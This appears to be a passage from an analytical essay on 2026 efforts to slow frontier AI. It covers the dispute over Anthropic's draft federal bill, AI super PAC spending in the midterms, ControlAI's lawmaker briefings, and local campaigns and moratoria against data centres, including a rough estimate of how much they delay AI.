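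*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collects the objections to the bill. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model on the market. Because the draft set no licensing standards for evaluators, Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could not raise the standards later, and states could not fill the gap.

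For anyone who wants a slowdown, the worst part of Anthropic's draft was probably its override of state powers. Hashim reports that the draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That could have removed one of the few existing ways to halt a frontier model. The nonprofits now suing in San Francisco might have found their case much harder to win. Hashim did think some parts of the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, such as its rules on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

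An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text, saying that it represented the company's published policy framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, then said that congressional staff had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out things Anthropic wanted. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept, whatever else it wants.

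In December, Amodei went further than Cimino, saying that the text was not even a proper first draft, that packaging it as a complete bill was a mistake, and that he had never read it himself. 凤凰网 reports that this admission drew much criticism online, including from people who thought a chief executive should not design laws for his own industry.

His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on the policies in the bill. They could both be true if the lobbying team took the draft more seriously than he did. Either way, the episode shows how much influence a draft can have, since legislative staff who are short of time may build on whatever text they are given. The subsidy theory of lobbying predicts this, and supplying drafts works equally well for a company that wants weak rules.

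Amodei has also asked for more than the draft contained. He published an essay on pacing in September, and Cimino said in October that its ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. In a second essay, in November, Amodei proposed legal limits on the speed of AI development. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

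### A bill that would stop development

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that the list of traits is broad enough to criminalise AI systems already in use.

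The bill had no realistic chance of becoming law in 2026. It was one of dozens of AI bills in Congress that month (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 expires. Sanders and Casar can reintroduce it in a Congress run by their own party. But President Trump favours rapid development, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so they would need to win over many Republicans.

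Casar seems to have taken account of this. According to Reason, he said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would resemble Amodei's proposed speed limits, so a member of Congress who wants to ban superintelligence and the head of a company racing to build more capable AI may lobby for similar language. The law could slow frontier AI a great deal, because AI systems already do much of the work of building their successors. It would also be difficult to write, because legislators would have to distinguish an AI that designs its own successor from one that helps an engineer fix bugs. Inspectors would need access to the companies' internal systems.

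The ban might also help milder bills by making them look moderate, though the experiments on radical groups give little reason to expect this, since extreme demands made politely did not raise support for moderates. But legislators bargaining over a bill may react differently from survey participants.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their critics both have professional lobbyists, but the companies have far more. Public Citizen counted more than 3,400 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, about twice as many as the year before. The count includes lobbyists for hospitals, universities and any other client that mentioned AI in a disclosure form, so only a minority lobbied on frontier models.

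In 2026 the fight over AI limits moved into elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation, and much of its money came from OpenAI investors and an OpenAI executive. Its main opponent, Public First, supports AI safeguards. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First's network in February 2026.

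Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's analysis of both networks' spending, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The summary reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future had made him its main target because of the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

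Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed also lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation.

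Public First has an obvious interest in saying so. The list of winners that the industry's groups can cite in response shows little, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent a combined $250 million. Their candidates won every safe race, but in competitive races most of the money went to candidates who lost.

A super PAC's win rate can be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose it backs 45 candidates in safe seats and five in close races. If all 45 win, along with two of the five, the super PAC can advertise a 94% success rate even if its money changed nothing.

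The losses are just as hard to interpret. Democrats did well across the country in November, so many of the Republicans backed by AI money would probably have lost even if no AI groups had taken part. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of the Democratic victories to anger over data centres, a separate issue from frontier safety laws. In the Bores race, both sides spent money, and nobody knows how Bores would have done without it. He told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

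Election results may also not show the spending's main effect. A state legislator who watched the industry spend millions against Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and that decision would not show up in any vote. Researchers could check whether legislators with ambitions for higher office sponsored fewer AI bills after the primary. But these legislators also saw voters turn against candidates with AI money in November, which could have encouraged them to write such bills.

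### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, campaigns against superintelligence by requesting meetings with as many lawmakers as it can. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) that she had briefed more than 70 British politicians between late 2024 and May 2025. Roughly a third sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

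About one in three of the politicians ControlAI had briefed signed its public statement, which calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025, more than 100 politicians had signed. The campaign's main aim is legislation, and it had achieved none by February 2026, when PauseAI was still complaining that the British government had produced no AI law.

ControlAI counts its own results, though anyone can check the published names. A harder problem is the lack of a comparison group. Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction risk may already be worried about it, and some might have signed after only an email. In the American experiments, legislators who got a lobbyist's briefing were no more likely to cosponsor a bill than those who didn't. ControlAI could run a similar test by randomly choosing which politicians to approach first, then comparing how many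 in each group had spoken about superintelligence in parliament six months later.

A signature also commits a politician to very little. The statement doesn't specify which models to regulate or whether development should stop, and a member of the governing party can sign it and then vote with the government. Still, a bill needs sponsors before it can pass, and ControlAI started with none. In the subsidy theory, the list of supporters is mainly valuable because ControlAI can use it to decide whom to help next.

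### Capture or compromise

Some campaigners think that working inside the policy process ruins a movement. One accusation is capture, in which advocates come to depend on companies and officials for access, money or jobs, and stop asking for things that would upset them. The other is that advocates keep their aims but settle for too little, because any law feels like a victory after years of work.

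The state laws seem to support the second accusation. CSIS finds that the strictest bills failed, while those that passed mostly wrote existing company practice into law. It calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator. If companies were already publishing safety frameworks, a law requiring them to do so changes little, except that it makes it harder for them to stop.

Evidence of capture is weaker. Many of the same researchers, companies and nonprofits helped shape the American and European laws, and some of the nonprofits shared funders, which would make it easy for a comfortable consensus to form. But when Anthropic's draft leaked, people at Encode and LawAI publicly attacked it within days, although Anthropic had been an ally on SB 53 and captured groups would have had good reason to keep quiet.

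Anthropic itself is one of the companies that the laws regulate. Its defenders have long argued that a safety-minded company at the frontier gets a say in policy and can use it to push for strong rules. Anthropic's work in Illinois supports this argument, but its federal draft weakens it, because the company asked for less than a bipartisan bill already offered, even though a summer of AI incidents had made stronger rules easier to pass. Mowshowitz, as quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone. The company had some reason to worry, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk and the government had restricted its models.

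Insiders reply that modest laws make stronger ones possible. Incident reports give legislators evidence, a state office that reads safety frameworks learns how to judge them, and a company that has already paid for compliance staff has less to lose from the next rule. The order of events fits this argument. California failed to enact an audit requirement in 2024 and 2025, but Illinois enacted one in 2026, in a law that shares much of SB 53's structure.

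The order of events doesn't prove that SB 53 led Illinois to require audits. Frontier models became much more capable over those two years and public concern grew, so Illinois might have required audits without SB 53. Modest laws can also block stronger ones, because legislators may consider the problem solved and a weak federal law could bar states from going further. This is why LawAI opposed a bill it called the best attempt so far.

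Building capacity also takes time that a campaign for a slowdown may not have. SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are due almost four years later. A law that limited training would be a much larger step than any taken so far. If the next laws add only better audits and faster reports, insiders will have built a system for documenting the danger in detail without the power to stop it.

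## Local campaigns against data centres

American law doesn't require a company to get permission to train a model, but building the data centre where the training happens usually takes several approvals. A model is a computer file, so its developer can copy it or move the work to another site without telling anyone. A data centre needs land zoned for it, a building permit and a large power connection, often with a new substation or transmission line. If it has its own gas turbines, it also needs an air permit. Neighbours can attend a hearing or challenge the decision at each of these steps, and they can usually show the personal stake that courts require because the harm they fear is next door.

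Local officials make most of these decisions, and a few hundred angry voters can remove them. In June 2023 residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a $100 million data centre. The new board cancelled the project a month later, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. The White House has told federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres (Stark 2026, *Data Center Pushback Hit Record Levels in Early 2026, Report Says*), but it has little control over county zoning.

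### The dispute in Prince William County

Opponents of a data centre project in Prince William County, Virginia, have tried nearly every method available to stop it. Two developers, QTS and Compass, wanted to build a $24.7 billion data centre campus called the Digital Gateway beside the Civil War battlefield at Manassas. Residents objected to the noise, the strain on the power grid and the damage to historic sites.

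Opponents of the data centre project began with public hearings, then turned to an election. In June 2023 Ann Wheeler, the county board chair, who supported the project, lost her party's primary to Deshundra Jefferson, who opposed it. The outgoing board still rezoned the land that December, after a hearing of about 27 hours and weeks before the new members took office.

Activist groups then filed at least three lawsuits. A judge dismissed one in October 2024, and the plaintiffs appealed. In August 2025 opponents won a ruling that the rezoning was void because the county had not properly advertised the hearing. The developers appealed. As in *Calvert Cliffs*, the opponents won on procedure, not on the merits of the campus. But 20 months after the board's vote, the developers still had no secure right to build.

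Residents could keep up their opposition for so long partly because they had organised. The Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition, founded in 2023, brings together 41 conservation, environmental and homeowners' groups. Inside Climate News' *Report Highlights Community Pushback Stalling $64 Billion in Data Center Development Nationwide* identifies Elena Schlossberg as one of the coalition's founders. Established groups can often pay for staff and lawyers, while a neighbourhood group formed to oppose one proposal mostly writes letters and speaks at meetings.

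The dispute may also change the rules for later projects. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the county moved to end "by-right" development, which lets an owner whose land is already zoned for data centres build one without a special vote.

Petitions are the easiest of these methods and probably the weakest. A petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter of 2026, but people anywhere can sign an online petition, so a county official can learn little from it about local voters.

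### How many projects opponents have stopped

Most national figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, which TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) describes as an AI intelligence company. Its researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They found that opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The number of opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 that quarter, according to the project's *Data center opposition has consolidated*.

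| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Groups at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | About 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

The surge in early 2026 did not continue into the second quarter. The number of affected projects fell by 40%, and the tracker added ten groups, down from 437 in the first quarter. That could mean opposition was levelling off, or that developers were proposing fewer projects in hostile places. The totals are also less exact than they look, since Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives the value for 2025 as both $152 billion and $156 billion.

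A project counts as blocked if officials refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and as delayed if its timetable has slipped but the developer is still seeking approval. In the tracker's first report, which runs to March 2025, $18 billion of projects were blocked and $46 billion delayed, so about 28% of the total was blocked. The public summary for early 2026 doesn't separate blocked projects from delayed ones, but Fortune (2026) reports more than 20 cancellations in that quarter. If both counts cover the same kinds of project, roughly a quarter of the 75 were cancelled. Headlines often count delayed projects as blocked, as The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* does.

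The tracker also can't establish why a project stalled, and its first report says that blaming opposition alone oversimplifies. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a developer that withdrew a 250-megawatt project in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents protested and petitioned against it. The developer blamed changes to zoning rules, which residents may have caused or the county may have wanted anyway.

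10a Labs sells the detailed version of each report and publishes a newsletter on the "political risks" facing data centres, so it has a commercial reason to find that opposition matters. It also defines opposition broadly, including groups that fight new power plants or transmission lines. But its counts may miss some cases, because it draws on public records and a project can stall without anyone reporting it.

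### Projects that come back

The largest project listed as blocked in the first report was a $14 billion campus near Phoenix, Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 after residents pressed officials not to rezone the land. Three months later Tract announced a similar project in the same area, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch counts a new proposal at another site nearby as a separate project, so the original $14 billion stayed in the blocked total.

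Another developer, DC Blox, withdrew a $500 million project near Richmond, Virginia, then three months later proposed a building a third of the size on the same site. Without these two projects, the blocked total falls from about $18 billion to about $3.3 billion. The campaigns still achieved something, since the Richmond neighbours would get a smaller building farther from their homes. But for someone who wants AI to advance more slowly, most of the blocked total represents a few months' delay at one site.

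Nobody seems to have tracked all the blocked projects to see how many reappeared elsewhere. The early cases may be a poor guide to later ones, because developers had more places willing to host them in 2024 than they do now. Resistance has since spread to places with no project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year pause after Google proposed a data centre across the state line in Minnesota, and that Harpersville, Alabama, passed one when developers approached its neighbours.

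Developers can sometimes overcome local opposition by suing instead of moving elsewhere. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. The developer had sued the township over its refusal, and the township settled. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* describes other developers suing to overturn local decisions. A small township may give in to such a suit even when it has a good case, because it can't afford to lose.

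### Local and state moratoria

A moratorium on data centres is usually a temporary stop on new approvals. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to impose one. Eight more jurisdictions approved moratoria in a single week that September, and Woodford County became the first in Kentucky to ban data centres permanently. The terms vary widely. Harpersville's pause lasts six months, while Independence County, Arkansas, has stopped approvals through 2031 to protect its water supply.

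States have moved more slowly. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026 on data centres that use 20 megawatts or more, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said she would have signed it if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay that had strong local support. On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, when Governor Hochul signed an executive order. The order halts new projects that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Oregon's governor got a similar result by asking the state's environmental regulator to pause permits (DCD, *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits*).

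The Texas moratorium was much less effective. According to *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026), Governor Greg Abbott announced a stop on project approvals in September 2026, during his re-election campaign. An automated system kept issuing construction permits for another month, and officials then suspended those it had issued for 17 data centres. Abbott lost in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium and predicted that he would lift his after the election. His office lifted it within weeks, which gave developers about two months to win approvals before she took office. As in Prince William County, officials who had lost an election used their remaining time in office to help projects that voters opposed.

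More pauses may follow. Data Center Working Group's *Briefing*, an invitation from a coalition that campaigns on data centres, counts nine governors or governors-elect who have promised or imposed a pause. A Virginia senator has proposed a three-year halt. Seventeen measures on data centres reached ballots in 2026. Campaigners call the November results a mandate, but in September Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently decides elections.

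In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed safeguards, including some against the dangers of AI itself. Congress has not passed the bill. Under New York's order, by contrast, the state could resume approvals once it had rules for power and water, regardless of how dangerous AI models had become.

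All these measures concern new data centres. Companies can keep training models in existing ones, and in most cases builders can finish those that already have approval. Even a strict moratorium would therefore take a year or more to affect how much computing power AI companies have.

### From blocked buildings to slower AI

Opponents have stopped a small share of what developers say they plan to build. Gizmodo, citing the energy news site Heatmap, reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of 25 projects in 2025, which together would have used 4.7 gigawatts. By the end of that year, developers had disclosed plans for 241 gigawatts in the United States, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of an analysis by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The cancelled projects equal about 2% of that total.

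Developers were actively working on only a third of the 241 gigawatts, and many of the other projects may never have had a chance of being built. The cancellations come to about 6% of that active third. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites the research firm Sightline Climate's finding that nearly six gigawatts opened in 2025, so opponents got roughly four-fifths as much capacity cancelled in a year as the industry opened. But the cancelled projects would have opened over several years, so this last comparison overstates the campaigns' effect.

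TechSpot reports that the projects blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026 made up more than half of the large ones Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. Data Center Watch looks for opposition, so it may be more likely to notice a project once people object to it, and the share among all new projects is probably lower. Heatmap found opponents contesting at least 99 of 770 planned projects, or 13%.

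There seems to be no published estimate of how long these campaigns have delayed frontier AI, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If the computing power available for AI doubles every year and campaigns permanently remove 6% of it, the industry reaches each level of computing power about a month later than it otherwise would (log₂(1/0.94) ≈ 0.09 years). If campaigns removed half of it, the delay would be a year.

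Even the one-month figure holds only if frontier training loses the same share of capacity as everything else. Data centres also run existing models for customers and do ordinary work such as storing files, and the tracker's totals don't separate buildings by purpose. A company short of space could put its next model first and delay less urgent work. The lost revenue might slow the company later, but the model could still arrive on time.

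The two sites most clearly intended for frontier developers both went ahead. Saline is part of Stargate, the building programme of OpenAI and its partners. In Texas, one of the first big projects approved after the moratorium was SpaceX's $24 billion data centre in the Rio Grande valley, with its own 750-megawatt gas plant. The moratorium lasted from September to mid-November, so it can't have delayed that project by more than about two and a half months. Two cases prove little, but the richest companies are also best able to sue a township, pay for a power plant or wait for a friendlier governor.

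Many projects would have been late even without local opposition. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports Sightline's forecast that 30 to 50% of the 140 data centres due to open in 2026 would miss their dates because of power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and opposition. Suppose a project has to wait three years for a power connection, and its neighbours hold up the zoning for 18 months. The neighbours add no delay if the developer can wait for both at once, but they add the full 18 months if the utility won't start until the land is zoned. Opposition could also add no delay if the project would have had to wait just as long for chips.

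But opponents can also delay a data centre's power supply. In Fairfax County, Virginia, neighbours failed to stop a data centre from getting initial approval in 2024, then opposed the substation and transmission lines it needed. Delays caused this way might be classified as power problems rather than as the result of local opposition.

Campaigns could matter more in future, because pauses in nine states would leave AI companies fewer places with both land and electricity. They could then build abroad, where they may meet the same resistance. The Next Web reports that Denmark has paused new grid connections for data centres. Some in the industry propose instead to spread the work over many smaller sites linked by fibre, which would give each community less to object to but affect more of them.

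### What the opponents want

Most opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water use and noise, and are not trying to slow AI. Many also worry about property values or the loss of open land. Democrats tend to stress the environment, while Republicans more often object to tax breaks and secrecy. This range of complaints helps to explain why the campaigns have so many supporters. Seven in ten Americans oppose a data centre near their home, according to a poll that Rogelberg cites. Zoning hearings also draw rural residents who would not attend a march at an AI company's office.

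Companies can afford to meet some of these complaints, so what Luders calls the concession cost is low. A developer can pay for its own grid upgrades, install cooling that recycles water, or build farther from houses, and a company spending $16 billion on a site can afford quieter fans. The veto in Maine supports this, since one town wanted its data centre and the governor sided with it. Data Center Watch's first report cites a survey in which most Americans supported building data centres in general but were sceptical of having one in their own community. That view gives them no reason to oppose a data centre in another state, or the model trained there.

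A company that builds its own power plant may protect its neighbours from higher electricity bills, but it also exposes them to turbine noise. Data Center Watch found that projects with their own power supply tend to attract extra opposition.

Some opponents have wider aims. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP have backed a coalition of 500 groups against unrestricted data centre construction. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, co-hosts the Data Center Working Group's briefing. BriefTea's *US data center projects worth $200 billion stalled* reports that the Climate Emergency Fund, which finances climate activists, has put half its money towards local groups. Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead researcher, told Fortune that both left and right now have arguments "against AI, against data centers". People who join over a water bill may come to accept those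 arguments after a year of meetings with people who make them. McCann found something similar in the pay equity campaign, but nobody appears to have surveyed data centre opponents before and after a dispute to see whether their views on AI changed.

The Working Group's account suggests that a moratorium is a second choice for many campaigners. Its members first asked legislators in Virginia and Georgia for transparency, state oversight, cleaner energy and protection from higher utility bills. Advocates began calling for a halt only after that legislation had failed repeatedly. If the industry accepts such rules in 2027, many of its opponents will have what they originally asked for, and campaigners who want slower AI will have to give them a different reason to keep campaigning.
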